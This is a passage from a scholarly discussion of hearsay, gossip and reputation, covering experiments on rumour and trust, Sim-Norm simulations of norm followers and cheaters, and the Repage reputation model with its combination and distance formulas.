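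Speakers behave as if hearsay protects them. In *Someone told me*, Giardini, Fitneva and Tamm (2019) asked speakers of English, Italian, Turkish and Estonian to imagine situations such as another parent asking which of two daycare centres they had visited was better. They could answer truthfully or falsely, and present the answer as their own knowledge or as second-hand. About nine in ten answers were true. Among English speakers, the odds of choosing the second-hand version were 21 times higher for a lie than for the truth, compared with about 8 times for Italian and Estonian speakers and 3 times for Turkish speakers. Participants were choosing from a list in imaginary situations, and the second-hand version in English and Italian also included "I don't know exactly", so it mixed hearsay with doubt. Still, their choices resemble the behaviour of the liar whom Sabater and colleagues described.

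Expressing doubt may not protect a speaker much. Mahr and Csibra cite work by Peter Collins and Ulrike Hahn in which speakers who said "I suspect that" and turned out to be wrong still lost credibility. This fits the theory quite well, because "I suspect he cheats" still states the speaker's own opinion, even if a weak one.

None of these experiments measured how the target of a rumour responds. Ben may forgive Anna for repeating a false rumour because she told him it was only a rumour. But John, the target, has still lost a patient, and may be as angry with her as if she had made it up.

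### Whether hearers discount it

If hearsay lowers belief about as much as it lowers blame, a speaker who wants to influence someone gains little by using it. Speakers can partly get around this by choosing a better source. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) had people rate the plausibility of rumours from 1 to 7. A rumour from "a friend" scored 3.4, and one from a friend of a friend in a position to know, such as a friend's father who works at the zoo, scored 4.1. The difference was smaller when they repeated the study. Citing one's own father at the zoo worked at least as well, but few people would try it, because listeners might know what their father does for a living, while a friend's father is difficult to trace.

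When participants passed a rumour on, they dropped the credible source in 36.5% of cases and invented one in only 3.1%. They also shortened the chain of sources, so that "a friend of a friend" became "a friend". When Altay and colleagues extended these results in a simulation where each person heard the rumour once, about 80% of rumours ended up attributed to an unspecified friend. This looks much like the loss of reference that turns a shared voice into a reputation, except that "a friend told me" still refers to one person, while "people say" attributes the claim to a group.

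Hearsay also remains effective because people can act on it without believing it. Bozoyan and Vogt (2016), in *The Impact of Third-Party Information on Trust*, asked participants to imagine buying concert tickets from a stranger online and paying in advance. A friend or another stranger then entered the chat and either praised the seller or warned against them, citing either their own experience or that "somebody told me". Praise from a stranger made no difference, and a friend's experience counted for more than a friend's gossip. Warnings reduced trust regardless of who gave them or what they were based on.

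This asymmetry makes sense given what the buyer could lose. Suppose the tickets cost €100 and are worth €120 to her. She should buy only if the chance of fraud is below one in six. If she starts at 10%, a rumour that the seller cheats might raise her estimate to 20%. She still thinks the seller is probably honest, but she should not buy. A favourable rumour that lowered her estimate to 5% would not change her decision, because she would have bought anyway. So hearers may heavily discount a bad rumour in their epistemic decision and still act on it in their pragmatic-strategic one, at least when they have other sellers to choose from.

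Laboratory games also suggest that people discount gossip less than they should. In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity* (2007), Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues had 14 groups of nine students play a helping game. Gossip influenced the students even when they could see the record it described. In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* (2021), players who knew that others might be lying still adjusted their private ratings to match the gossip. Praise moved their ratings by 7.4 points and criticism by 5.1, so bad news does not always have the larger effect.

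Outside the laboratory, it is less clear how often people repeat things they do not believe. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) sent 309 Dutch adults four text messages a day for ten days, asking about their latest gossip, and collected 5,284 reports. About 75% of the gossip came from first-hand experience, which makes it closer to image than to reputation. Receivers considered 63% of what they heard definitely true, and hearing it from more people did not make them believe it more. Because receivers believed most of what they heard, evaluations could spread widely without anyone repeating a claim they doubted. The researchers did not ask senders whether they believed what they passed on, so some may not have.

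These people also had a simpler way of avoiding retaliation than careful wording. They gossiped with friends about people whom neither of them liked much, and who were therefore unlikely to hear about it. On a scale from 0 to 100, they valued their relationship with the listener at 71 and with the target at 48. When the gossip was about someone breaking a norm, they valued their relationship with the target 21 points lower still, and the listener was also less close to the target.

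## Whether reputation makes it cheaper to follow a norm

The claim that gossip makes social control less burdensome rests partly on Sim-Norm, a family of simulations in which agents compete for food. The Rome group built it in the 1990s to study why anyone would follow a norm that others break. The main results appeared in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci, 1998).

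### Fighting over food

Fifty agents live on a grid of 10 by 10 cells whose opposite edges join, so it has no border. The grid always holds 25 items of food. Each is worth 20 units of strength, an agent's store of energy, and when an agent eats one, another appears in a random cell. Agents start with 40 units and lose one with each step. They eat if they have food, otherwise walk towards any food they can see or smell, and consider attacking only if there is none. Eating takes time, and an agent can attack only a neighbour who is eating. If the attacker is stronger, it takes the food.

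Each agent follows one of three strategies. Blind agents attack any eater within reach. Strategic agents attack only eaters who are no stronger than they are. Normative agents follow the finder-keeper norm, under which food belongs to the agents it appeared next to. They may not attack an agent that is eating its own food, but they may attack one that is eating someone else's.

After 2000 turns the researchers recorded the agents' mean strength, the standard deviation of strength (as a measure of inequality), and the number of attacks, and averaged each over 100 runs. Conte and Castelfranchi first compared the strategies in 1995, in populations where every agent used the same one. Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, and Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, repeated the comparison with new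 programs. The table gives mean strength, with the number of attacks in brackets.

| Everyone is | Original | Saam and Harrer | Hales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4287 (9235) | 4848 (14,134) | 3863 (15,943) |
| Strategic | 4727 (4634) | 5962 (5798) | 4134 (5120) |
| Normative | 5585 (3018) | 7405 (1809) | 4451 (940) |

The numbers differ a good deal, mainly because agents all acted at once in the original program but took turns in the later ones. With turns, several attackers could no longer hit one victim at the same moment. Hales's normative agents also refused to attack anyone stronger than themselves, which may explain why they fought so little. The strategies still rank in the same order in all three programs.

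Normative populations do better partly because fighting uses up energy. In Hales's program, each side loses 4 units in an attack. At that rate, each agent in the original blind population would have lost about 1480 units through attacks, against about 480 in the normative one, which accounts for three quarters of the difference in their strength. By the same calculation, fighting accounts for less than a third of the difference between the strategic and normative populations. Much of the rest probably comes from interrupted meals, since a thief has to start preparing the food again and may itself be robbed before it can eat.

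### Whether the norm makes agents more equal

In the original runs, the standard deviation of strength was 604 among normative agents, 1443 among blind ones and 1775 among strategic ones. Conte and Castelfranchi concluded that norms of this kind seem to reduce inequality. Saam and Harrer doubted that this would hold in an already unequal society. They drew on Marx's idea that norms serve the ruling class, and a norm that protects possessions benefits those who have a lot the most.

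To test this, Saam and Harrer added inheritance. Once every 100 turns, an agent could pair up with a neighbour. The two pooled their strength, divided it between two children and died. When the children inherited equal shares, inequality almost disappeared, and the normative population was still the most equal. When one child received 90% and the other 10%, the standard deviation rose to 7662 in the blind population, 9304 in the strategic one and 11,392 in the normative one. They concluded that the norm now produced the most inequality.

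This conclusion depends on how one measures inequality. Normative agents were also much stronger on average, at 7404 units against 4852 for blind agents, so the same relative inequality would produce larger absolute differences among them. The standard deviation was 1.54 times the mean in the normative population and 1.58 times the mean in the blind one, practically the same. In another set of runs, where food that appeared beside a strong agent was worth more, inequality relative to the mean was again lower among normative agents. Saam and Harrer showed that the norm cannot offset a very unequal system of inheritance, but they did not show that the norm makes the poor relatively poorer.

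### Norm followers among cheaters

Following a norm is harder when others ignore it, so Castelfranchi and colleagues mixed equal numbers of normative agents and strategic agents, which they called cheaters. The cheaters could take food from any weaker norm follower, while the norm followers left the cheaters' own food alone.

In the next version, norm followers had memory. They applied the norm to every agent until it attacked them while they were eating their own food. They then recorded it as a cheater and attacked it whenever it was no stronger than they were. In the last version, they also shared their lists of cheaters. A norm follower copied the names on a neighbour's list unless it regarded that neighbour as a cheater. Hales repeated all three experiments, and the table shows mean strength in both sets of runs.

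| What norm followers know | Cheaters, original | Norm followers, original | Cheaters, Hales | Norm followers, Hales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about who cheats | 5897 | 2634 | 5384 | 2800 |
| Who has attacked them | 5973 | 3764 | 5329 | 2870 |
| That, and what neighbours tell them | 4968 | 4734 | 4317 | 3880 |

Giardini and colleagues later wrote that first-hand evaluations gave norm followers no significant advantage. That claim fits Hales's runs, where memory alone added 70 units, better than the original runs, where it added 1130. In both, though, norm followers who relied only on their own memories remained far behind the cheaters. Gossip closed about nine tenths of the remaining gap in the original runs and about four fifths in Hales's.

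Gossip helps because learning first-hand is slow. With 25 cheaters and 25 norm followers, each norm follower has to be attacked by each cheater, 625 attacks in total, before they can all identify every cheater. If norm followers pass what they know from neighbour to neighbour, one attack by each cheater is enough, or 25 in total.

Knowing who cheats permits norm followers to take a cheater's food, but the rules give them no way to avoid the cheater and do not prevent it from attacking them. When Castelfranchi and colleagues introduced gossip, attacks by norm followers rose from 1284 to 2031 and attacks by cheaters fell from 3142 to 2417, so the total hardly changed.

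Total strength hardly changed either. Cheaters and norm followers each made up half the population, so its mean strength is the average of the two groups' means, which was 4869 without gossip and 4851 with it. In Hales's runs, it was about 4100 with or without gossip. Gossip therefore moved strength from cheaters to norm followers without making the population stronger or more peaceful overall. Castelfranchi and colleagues accurately describe this as redistributing the costs of the norm. Mean strength would have been much higher, at 5585, if everyone had followed the norm.

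In the original runs with gossip, cheaters still averaged 234 units more than norm followers. Across runs, the standard deviation was 309 for the cheaters' average and 301 for the norm followers'. If the two averages varied independently, norm followers would have come out ahead in roughly three runs out of ten. A difference of 234 across 100 runs is too large to be chance, so following the norm still left agents worse off on average, but by a small amount compared with the variation between runs.

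Castelfranchi and colleagues also varied how crowded the grid was. Norm followers did better on crowded grids, but without gossip they did worse than the cheaters at every density. When the two groups were equal in size, norm followers did best by retaliating only against cheaters who were no stronger than themselves, but when the groups were unequal, they did best by attacking every known cheater.

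In *Reproduction of Normative Agents*, Paolucci and Conte (1999) compared how well the strategies reproduced. According to Squazzoni, the 2002 book reports that norm followers could not compete with cheaters over the generations unless children inherited their parents' knowledge of who cheated. With that knowledge, norm followers reproduced faster than cheaters. Without it, each child had to learn about every cheater again.

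### Gossip without retaliation

In Sim-Norm, norm followers profit from gossip by robbing cheaters, which leaves open whether gossip helps agents who never rob anyone. Younger (2004), in *Reciprocity, Normative Reputation, and the Development of Mutual Obligation in Gift-Giving Societies*, simulated agents modelled on hunter-gatherers. Half of them shared food and information with the agents they met, and the other half stole from anyone weaker. The sharers never stole, but they could refuse to give anything to a known thief.

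In a run designed to resemble the 1998 experiment, 30 sharers and 30 thieves lived together for 4000 turns, and a single theft gave the thief a permanent bad reputation with its victim. Sharers ended with a mean strength of −791 and thieves with 901. (Agents could survive with negative strength.) When sharers told one another about thieves, the figures were −466 and 574. Gossip closed about two fifths of the gap, much less than in Sim-Norm, as one would expect if refusing gifts is a weaker response than taking food back. The average over both groups was 55 without gossip and 54 with it, so here too gossip only redistributed strength.

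### Judging whole groups

During a stay at Conte and Paolucci's institute in late 2001, Hales simulated the contagion of reputation, which their own simulations leave out. In this version every agent visibly belongs to a group, as if it wore a coloured badge, and norm followers remember only which groups contain cheaters. A single attack by one member gives the whole group a permanent bad reputation.

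Learning is even faster if all the cheaters belong to groups of their own. Five attacks are enough to identify 25 cheaters in five groups, or one attack if all 25 are in the same group. The table gives the results with gossip.

| How agents judge one another | Strength of cheaters | Strength of norm followers | Attacks by norm followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As individuals | 4317 | 3880 | 1489 |
| In ten groups, filled at random | 4286 | 3820 | 2400 |
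| In ten groups, each all cheaters or all norm followers | 3906 | 4370 | 1874 |
| In two groups, one of cheaters and one of norm followers | 3730 | 4559 | 2025 |
| In the same two groups, after one member of each changes places | 4146 | 3993 | 2561 |

When the stereotype was accurate, norm followers overtook the cheaters, which never happened in the experiments where agents judged individuals. Swapping two of the 50 agents between the groups removed this advantage. As soon as the cheater placed among the norm followers robbed someone, the whole group got a bad reputation, and the norm followers began to rob one another.

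False accusations could also spread without anyone lying. Suppose a cheater from the red group robs a norm follower from the blue group. The victim regards all reds as cheaters and takes food from a red who has done nothing wrong. That red concludes that blues are cheaters and tells its neighbours. Hales observes that a group can keep its good name only if its members do not rob anyone who still has a good name with many others, even if they themselves think that agent is a cheater. These agents could not do this because they could not reason about their own reputation.

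Hales's results also show a weakness in comparing the strength of the two sides. After the exchange, norm followers trailed the cheaters by only 153 units, compared with 437 with accurate gossip about individuals. But they narrowed the gap by abandoning the norm, since they now treated everybody as a cheater. In Sim-Norm, too, norm followers who learn who the cheaters are stop following the norm towards half the population. A small gap can therefore mean either that following the norm puts agents at little disadvantage or that hardly anyone is following it.

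Hales also found that the advantage of accurate stereotypes was larger when norm followers were in the majority, but that cheaters did better when norm followers were in the minority. Norm followers might therefore find it hard to establish themselves in a population of cheaters unless they lived close together.

### Cheaters who look honest

In the Sim-Norm experiments where agents judged individuals, norm followers had incomplete but correct information. They might not yet know that an agent cheated, but they never listed an honest agent as a cheater. Conte and Paolucci allowed for errors and bluffing in the last simulation of their 2002 book, which Squazzoni describes. Norm followers now kept a record of honest agents as well as cheaters. They might record a stronger neighbour as honest if it did not attack, although it could be a cheater that had held back out of self-interest. An agent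 that heard conflicting reports from its neighbours chose one at random, and copying also introduced errors into the lists.

With these changes, some cheaters wrongly acquired a good reputation, which Conte and Paolucci call leniency, and some norm followers wrongly acquired a bad one, which they call calumny. Leniency gave cheaters a considerable advantage, while calumny did norm followers little harm. Giardini and colleagues report that once cheaters bluffed and optimistic errors spread, norm followers lost everything they had gained from reputation.

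The difference makes sense given the rules. A cheater with a good reputation can rob norm followers without retaliation. Norm followers may also start to believe its reports, since they accept reports only from agents they think are honest. A norm follower with a bad reputation loses its protection against other norm followers, but cheaters would have attacked it anyway.

Conte and Paolucci concluded from this that norm followers should pass on bad news about others even if it is uncertain, but good news only if it is certain. This may be sound advice for a single norm follower, but it looks dangerous as a rule for everyone, because in Hales's experiment false bad reputations spread until nobody followed the norm. False accusations do little harm to norm followers only while most of them still have a good reputation with one another.

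Younger's longer simulations, in which agents could mate as well as share and reputations could recover, show how leniency can arise from a reasonable way of combining opinions. When one sharer told another its opinion of a third agent, the listener averaged that opinion with its own. A thief's mate thought well of the thief and could pass this opinion on to the thief's victims. For example, if a victim rates a thief at −20 and hears a rating of +100, its new opinion is +40, and it will share food with the thief again. Among agents without families or leaders, this gossip lowered the sharers' mean strength from −133 to −167 and raised the thieves' from 170 to 193. These are averages of only five runs, and the sharers' figure varied considerably between runs.

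Younger was more interested in mutual obligation, which the program measured by adding up everyone's opinions of an agent. With gossip, this total rose from 890 to 2760 for sharers and from 360 to 1880 for thieves. Younger took this as a sign of a more cohesive society, in which people seldom cast someone out for a single offence. However, agents did not share at a higher rate. Averaging gives a good opinion of an agent to listeners who have never dealt with it, so the total can grow without anyone sharing more. Younger also found that gossip mattered less in families and other close groups, where agents learned about one another directly.

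### What the agents tell one another

Talking uses no energy and no turn in Sim-Norm, so norm followers have no reason to keep quiet. In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, Santos studied a model of indirect reciprocity in which agents give up some payoff to report on others. Only two norms could then sustain cooperation, and only if agents could anticipate whether their opponents would report them. Sim-Norm cannot show whether its norm followers would still share their lists if they had to give up a meal to talk.

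In the 1998 experiments each agent keeps its strategy for the whole run, so cheaters cannot start obeying the norm in response to gossip, though Giardini and colleagues suggest that gossip may press them to. Once norm followers gossiped, cheaters attacked less often, probably because fewer norm followers were weaker than the cheaters. Saam and Harrer objected that the cheaters do not really break a norm, since nobody has imposed it on them. They argued that if anyone breaks the norm, it is the norm followers who stop respecting the cheaters' food.

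Saam and Harrer built an alternative model in which the norm applied to everyone and norm followers punished violators. Each time, the punisher lost 4 units and the violator lost 6, but the punisher also gained power, which made the food near it more nutritious. Strategic agents still finished far ahead of norm followers, at 6195 against 2086. Saam and Harrer considered this model incomplete because agents could accumulate power but never used it up.

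Sim-Norm also starts with the norm already in place. In *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes*, Flentge, Polani and Uthmann (2001) let agents learn from their neighbours to respect other agents' land. Populations that respected possession were much more likely to survive, although the individuals who respected it were worse off in the short term. Punishment could establish the norm as long as punishing did not disadvantage the punishers. Gossip might therefore work as a sanction that burdens the punisher less, but the agents in this model could not talk.

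The more serious limitation for Conte and Paolucci's theory is that the agents pass on only evaluations they believe. When a norm follower hears that a neighbour has listed someone as a cheater, it adds the name to its own list and acts on it. In the theory's terms it has accepted an image, and Giardini and colleagues write that the agents exchange images. No agent can record that others call someone a cheater while doubting it, as Anna does with the rumour about John. Even in the simulation with false reputations, agents believe the false evaluations that they accept and pass on. The experiments are therefore good evidence that norm followers benefit from talking to one another, but agents that each keep a single list of cheaters are enough to produce the result. Testing the distinction between image and reputation would require comparing norm followers who pass on only what they believe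 with others who also repeat what they merely hear.

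## Repage, a program that keeps image and reputation apart

An agent that repeats rumours it does not believe has to store them separately from its own opinions. Sabater and colleagues wrote Repage to make this possible, and published its Java code. A designer can add it as a module to an agent that already has goals and makes plans. Pinyol (2011), in *Milking the Reputation Cow*, describes it as a model of epistemic decisions. Repage works out which evaluations the evidence supports, and the rest of the agent decides whom to deal with and what to tell others.

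### Memory, detectors and analyzer

Repage's memory consists of entries, which Sabater and colleagues call predicates. Most entries contain an evaluation of one target in one role, so Anna could have one entry for Carla as an informer and another for Carla as a driver. The memory also records which entries each one depends on. Suppose Anna finds out that Dario's last warning about a plumber was wrong, and rates him lower as an informer. Repage then reduces the strength of everything Dario has told her, including what he said about John, and recalculates the entries that relied on it. If Anna had merged Dario's opinion into a single score for John, she could not easily remove it.

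Detectors are small routines that add entries to the memory and remove entries that have become useless. Each detector responds to certain types of entry. When a message arrives, a detector creates a new entry from it, which may set off another detector, and so on until the memory contains an image or a reputation.

The analyzer looks for ways to make evaluations more accurate and to resolve contradictions between them. It might suggest asking another informer or testing a seller with a small purchase. The agent's planner, the module that chooses its actions, can follow these suggestions or ignore them.

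### How an opinion and a rumour travel through the program

Entries belong to different levels, starting with raw information at the bottom. The table shows the first four.

| Level | Entries that lead to an image | Entries that lead to a reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contracts, their fulfilment, and messages about what someone thinks | Messages about what people say |
| 2 | Outcomes and valued messages | Valued messages |
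| 3 | Shared evaluations | Shared voices |
| 4 | Candidate images and images | Candidate reputations and reputations |

Suppose Anna keeps her evaluations of dentists in Repage. When John fills one of her teeth, the contract is what he promised and the fulfilment is what she got. A detector compares the two and creates an outcome, which is her evaluation of that appointment.

Carla then tells Anna, "I think John is a bad dentist". A detector weighs this message by Anna's image of Carla as an informer and stores the result as a valued message. If Dario and Elena also tell Anna what they think of John, another detector combines the three opinions into a shared evaluation. If Carla said "Elena thinks John is a bad dentist", that message would follow the same path, since it is also about what someone thinks. The shared evaluation and Anna's own outcomes produce a candidate image, an evaluation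 that still has too little support or rests on inconsistent information. It becomes an image when its strength reaches a certain level.

A week later, Carla tells Anna "people say John is a bad dentist". A detector weighs this message too, but the valued message contributes to a shared voice, which produces a candidate reputation. The candidate becomes a reputation when it is strong enough. Anna's appointments do not affect this reputation because, as Pinyol and colleagues explain, Repage calculates reputations only from what others report about reputation. The rumour does not affect her image of John either.

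Pinyol adds that Repage produces only the supporting material for an agent's beliefs. A bad reputation may still influence the agent's opinion of someone, but this happens in the agent's later reasoning, outside Repage.

The theory does not specify how many voices Anna needs to hear before she concludes that John has a reputation. In Repage, she needs enough to bring the candidate reputation up to the required strength. But the program does not reproduce the loss of reference that is supposed to accompany this step. The reputation remains linked to the messages behind it, so Anna could look up which colleagues told her about the rumour, though not where they heard it. Sabater and colleagues see this link as an advantage because the agent can examine where a result came from.

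A fifth level contains two more types of entry. A certainty marks information that the agent relies on completely. A cognitive dissonance marks a contradiction between two pieces of information about the same target, if both matter to the agent. For example, Anna's appointments may suggest that John is excellent, while Elena, whose judgement she trusts, thinks he is bad. The stronger and more important the contradiction, the more reason Anna has to investigate it. A target can have a good image and a bad reputation without causing a cognitive dissonance.

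### Checking informers

Repage also updates the agent's opinion of its informers. Once Anna has an image of John, a detector compares it with what Carla said she thought of him and creates a confirmation. A close match improves Anna's image of Carla as an informer, and a poor match damages it. A confirmation usually counts for less than an outcome, because it compares one opinion with another.

Messages about reputation do not produce confirmations. This follows from the argument that people who report a rumour do not vouch for its content. So someone who invents a rumour about John risks nothing with a listener who uses Repage, even if the listener knows that John is an excellent dentist. Mahr and Csibra's experiment showed that human listeners are less forgiving.

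Repage could check rumours in a way that fits the theory if a detector compared Carla's report with the reputation Anna has pieced together from everyone else. The program already partly allows for this, because it rates an informer separately for image and for reputation. But without confirmations, Anna's rating of Carla as a source of rumours can change only if other people tell her how good a source Carla is.

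### Five weights and a strength

An evaluation in Repage consists of six numbers. Five are non-negative weights, *w*₁ to *w*₅, which add up to one and correspond to the levels very bad, bad, neutral, good and very good. For example, {0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0} puts most of the weight on very bad. The sixth number is the strength *s*, which can be any positive number and measures how firmly the evaluation is supported. An agent can therefore be very sure that someone is moderately good, or have only a vague idea that someone is very good.

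Sabater and colleagues chose this format because people do not tell each other that Jane is "0.234 good". They might say she is good or very good, and the listener may not remember which. Sabater and colleagues treat the weights as a fuzzy set, meaning a set that things can partly belong to, so a seller can be partly good and partly very good. They consider the network of entries the important part of the model and think a different rating scale should give similar results.

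To combine evaluations, Repage multiplies their weights level by level and then divides by the total so that they add up to one again. If the evaluations are *a* and *b*, the new weight on level *i* is

*w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + *a*₃*b*₃ + *a*₄*b*₄ + *a*₅*b*₅).

Suppose two people both give a seller {0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3}. Multiplying the matching values gives 0.01, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09, which add up to 0.24. Dividing each product by this total gives about {0.04, 0.04, 0.17, 0.38, 0.38}, which is more definite than either report.

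An average would have left the weights as they were. An earlier fuzzy model by Carbo and colleagues had used averaging, but Sabater and colleagues rejected it, mainly because a source who knows nothing would make a confident evaluation less certain. The flat evaluation {0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2} favours no level and so contains no information. If Anna is sure that John is very good and then asks someone who has no idea, she should be just as sure afterwards. Multiplication gives this result because multiplying every weight by 0.2 does not change their proportions, which makes the flat evaluation the identity. Averaging {0, 0, 0, 0, 1} with the flat evaluation would give {0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6}, so Anna would become less sure.

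Multiplication also has a problem, because a single zero permanently rules out a level. If one person reports {0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0} and another reports {0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5}, every product is zero and Repage would have to divide by zero.

Repage avoids this by using the strength to flatten each evaluation before multiplying. It uses the arctangent function to convert the strength into a number λ between 0 and 1. The simplest such formula is λ = (2/π) arctan *s*, which gives 0.5 for a strength of 1 and about 0.94 for a strength of 10. Each weight *w* then becomes λ*w* + (1 − λ)/5, so a weak evaluation becomes nearly flat and a strong one hardly changes. No weight can be zero unless the strength is infinite. With a strength of 1, the two contradictory reports become {0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1} and {0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.35, 0.35}, and their combination is about {0.23, 0.23, 0.07, 0.23, 0.23}. Anna would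 conclude that John is probably not average, but she would not know whether he is good or bad.

### Where the strength comes from

The strength of an outcome is proportional to what the agent invested in it (in a market, the price). With the formula above, a perfect purchase of strength 1 favours "very good" over every other level by 6 to 1, and one of strength 10 favours it by about 75 to 1. This rule is crude, because a dentist's expensive crown does not necessarily reveal ten times as much about his skill as a cheap filling, although a dishonest dentist has more to gain from doing the crown badly.

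Repage reduces the strength of a message according to the listener's image of the informer. It multiplies the five weights of that image, from very bad to very good, by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the products and divides by 5. For example, if Anna rates Carla {0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0} as an informer, the sum is 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.4, and Carla's messages keep 2.4/5 = 0.48 of their strength. The content of a message does not change, so a rating of "very bad" from an unreliable informer remains "very bad" but counts for less.

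Because the formula divides by 5, even a perfect informer, rated {0, 0, 0, 0, 1}, gets a factor of only 4/5 = 0.8. Sabater and colleagues do not explain this. Dividing by 4 would have let a perfect informer's messages keep their full strength. The cap of 0.8 might be useful, since it weakens hearsay each time someone passes it on, but it looks more like a side effect of the formula than a deliberate choice.

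The formula also gives the same factor, 0.4, to an informer Anna knows nothing about, one who is definitely average, and one whom half of her friends call excellent and the other half call a liar. It does not use the strength of Anna's image of the informer, so an image supported by one confirmation can count as much as one supported by fifty. An informer rated very bad gets a factor of zero, so Repage ignores what he reports. Anna therefore could not use the messages of someone who always said the opposite of the truth, although they would be as useful as an honest person's.

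Under these rules, if Carla tells Anna that John is {0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0} with a strength of 2, Carla's factor of 0.48 reduces the strength to 0.96, and flattening changes the message to about {0.35, 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10}. If Anna has had one perfect appointment with John, also of strength 2, combining it with the message gives "very good" a weight of about 0.60 and leaves about 0.31 on "bad" and "very bad" together. After a second perfect appointment, the weight of "very good" is about 0.95. After six years of appointments, Carla's opinion would make almost no difference.

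### Comparing two evaluations

Confirmations require a measure of the distance between two evaluations. Repage takes the absolute difference between the weights at each level, *d*ᵢ = |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|, and finds their centre, *c* = Σ*i*·*d*ᵢ / Σ*d*ᵢ. The distance is then Σ*d*ᵢ·|*i* − *c*|, which is large when the differences are large and far apart on the scale.

For "good" and "very good", the differences are 1 at levels 4 and 5, the centre is 4.5, and the distance is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For "very bad" and "very good", the centre is 3 and the distance is 2 + 2 = 4. So when each evaluation has all its weight on one level, the distance is the number of steps between the two levels.

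The measure works less well when the agent is uncertain. The distance from a flat evaluation to "very good" is 2.1, while the distance from "neutral" to "very good" is 2. Carla's praise of John would therefore seem slightly more wrong to Anna if her image of him were flat than if she knew he was mediocre. Comparing a message with an image makes sense only if the image is reasonably clear.

### Whether Repage counts the same opinion twice

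Multiplication is the right way to combine evaluations if they are independent. Suppose a seller belongs to exactly one of the five levels, and the buyer considers all five equally likely before hearing any reports. If each report gives the probabilities that follow from its own separate evidence, Bayes' rule gives exactly Repage's formula. Reports from two buyers who each dealt with the seller and were fairly satisfied are better evidence than a report from one, so the combined evaluation should be more definite.

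But if both buyers are only repeating what Elena told them, the second report adds nothing, and the right answer is still {0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3}. Repage would give {0.04, 0.04, 0.17, 0.38, 0.38} either way. With ten such reports at full strength, the combined weight on "bad" and "very bad" falls from 0.2 to less than 0.0001, even though all ten come from one person who was not very sure. An average has the opposite fault, since it would not become more definite even if ten people had formed their opinions separately.

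Flattening weakens this effect but does not remove it. If each report has a strength of 0.96, as Carla's message did, two copies of Elena's opinion combine to about {0.11, 0.11, 0.19, 0.30, 0.30}, which is close to what Elena said. With three copies the result is more definite than her opinion, and with ten the combined weight on "bad" and "very bad" is below 0.01. The strength of the new entry also tends to rise with the number of entries it combines, so copies can help turn a candidate image into an image.

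The program that Sabater and colleagues describe does not prevent this. Repage records who sent each message, but not how the sender arrived at the opinion. If Carla and Dario both say "Elena thinks John is bad", their messages both name Elena as the source, and a detector could in principle count her opinion only once. Sabater and colleagues do not describe such a detector, and it would not help if Carla and Dario had come to agree with Elena and now reported her opinion as their own. Confirmations can expose unreliable informers, but only after the agent has formed an image of the target, and the copies may have misled the agent by then.

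Copied reports are less of a problem for reputation than for image. If Carla and Dario both report the rumour about John, Anna is right to count them separately when she judges how far it has spread, even if both heard it from Elena. Repage stores their messages as a shared voice, so it does not treat them as two independent judgements of John's work. Keeping image and reputation apart protects against double counting as long as people say when they are repeating a rumour.

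### An unknown informer and a trial purchase

Sabater and colleagues demonstrate the program with a buyer who wants to deal with an unknown seller. An informer tells the buyer that its own image of the seller is very good. The buyer does not know the informer either, so Repage uses a default image of the informer, which is usually quite low.

Suppose the default gives a factor of 0.2 and the message was {0, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.7} with a strength of 2. After flattening, the message is about {0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.22, 0.32}. The buyer now has a candidate image that leans slightly towards good, as in the Repage demonstration, but it is too weak to act on.

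Six other agents then send the buyer their images of the informer. Three call it a good source and three a bad one, and none mentions the seller. The six messages are enough to replace the default with a proper image of the informer, but they cancel each other out. If they are equally strong and exactly opposed, the factor becomes 0.4. This is better than the default, but the buyer still cannot decide whether to trust the seller.

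The buyer then makes a small purchase, which risks little, and is completely satisfied. The outcome turns the candidate image of the seller into a full, positive image. Repage compares this image with what the informer said, finds them similar, and creates a positive confirmation. This raises the informer's rating, which strengthens its original message and therefore the image of the seller.

The better image could now confirm the informer again, and the cycle could repeat endlessly. Sabater and colleagues regard only the first round as significant and call the later ones "echoes". To stop them, Repage passes on a change only if the new value differs significantly from the previous one. For example, if each round's change were a tenth of the one before, the changes would be 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and a threshold of 0.05 would stop the process after the second round.

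The threshold keeps the loop from running forever, but the first round still partly compares the informer's praise with itself, because that praise contributed to the buyer's good image of the seller. This hardly matters in the demonstration, where the praise counted for little before the purchase. It would matter more if the buyer had formed its image mainly from the informer's messages and a few copies of them, since the informer would then seem reliable because the buyer had believed it. Repage could avoid this by using the links between entries to recalculate the image without the informer's contribution before making the comparison.

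A small purchase is also an unreliable test of whether a seller will cheat, because someone planning to keep the money from one large sale has good reason to behave well on small ones. Repage offers some protection by giving a small purchase little weight, since the strength of an outcome depends on the price. In the demonstration, however, one small purchase was enough to give the seller a full image.

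ReGreT, Sabater-Mir's earlier trust model, produces numbers similar to Repage's in this situation, but the results differ once informers begin to report rumours.

### Rules that the designers set by hand

Repage adjusts the strength of entries with rules that Sabater and colleagues call biases. One gives more weight to negative information than to positive, as psychologists have found people do when they form impressions of others. Another gives more weight to direct experience than to others' reports, a choice that Sabater and colleagues justify by common sense.

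They add that common sense is right to favour direct experience if nobody involved is much of an expert, but that the opposite bias may be more reasonable in a specialised field. Anna can tell whether John is friendly and whether a filling hurt, but another dentist who has looked at her teeth could judge his work better than she can after six years of appointments. They also suggest that an agent may use different biases for different decisions, relying mostly on its own experience when it forms an image but preferring to pass on what others have said.

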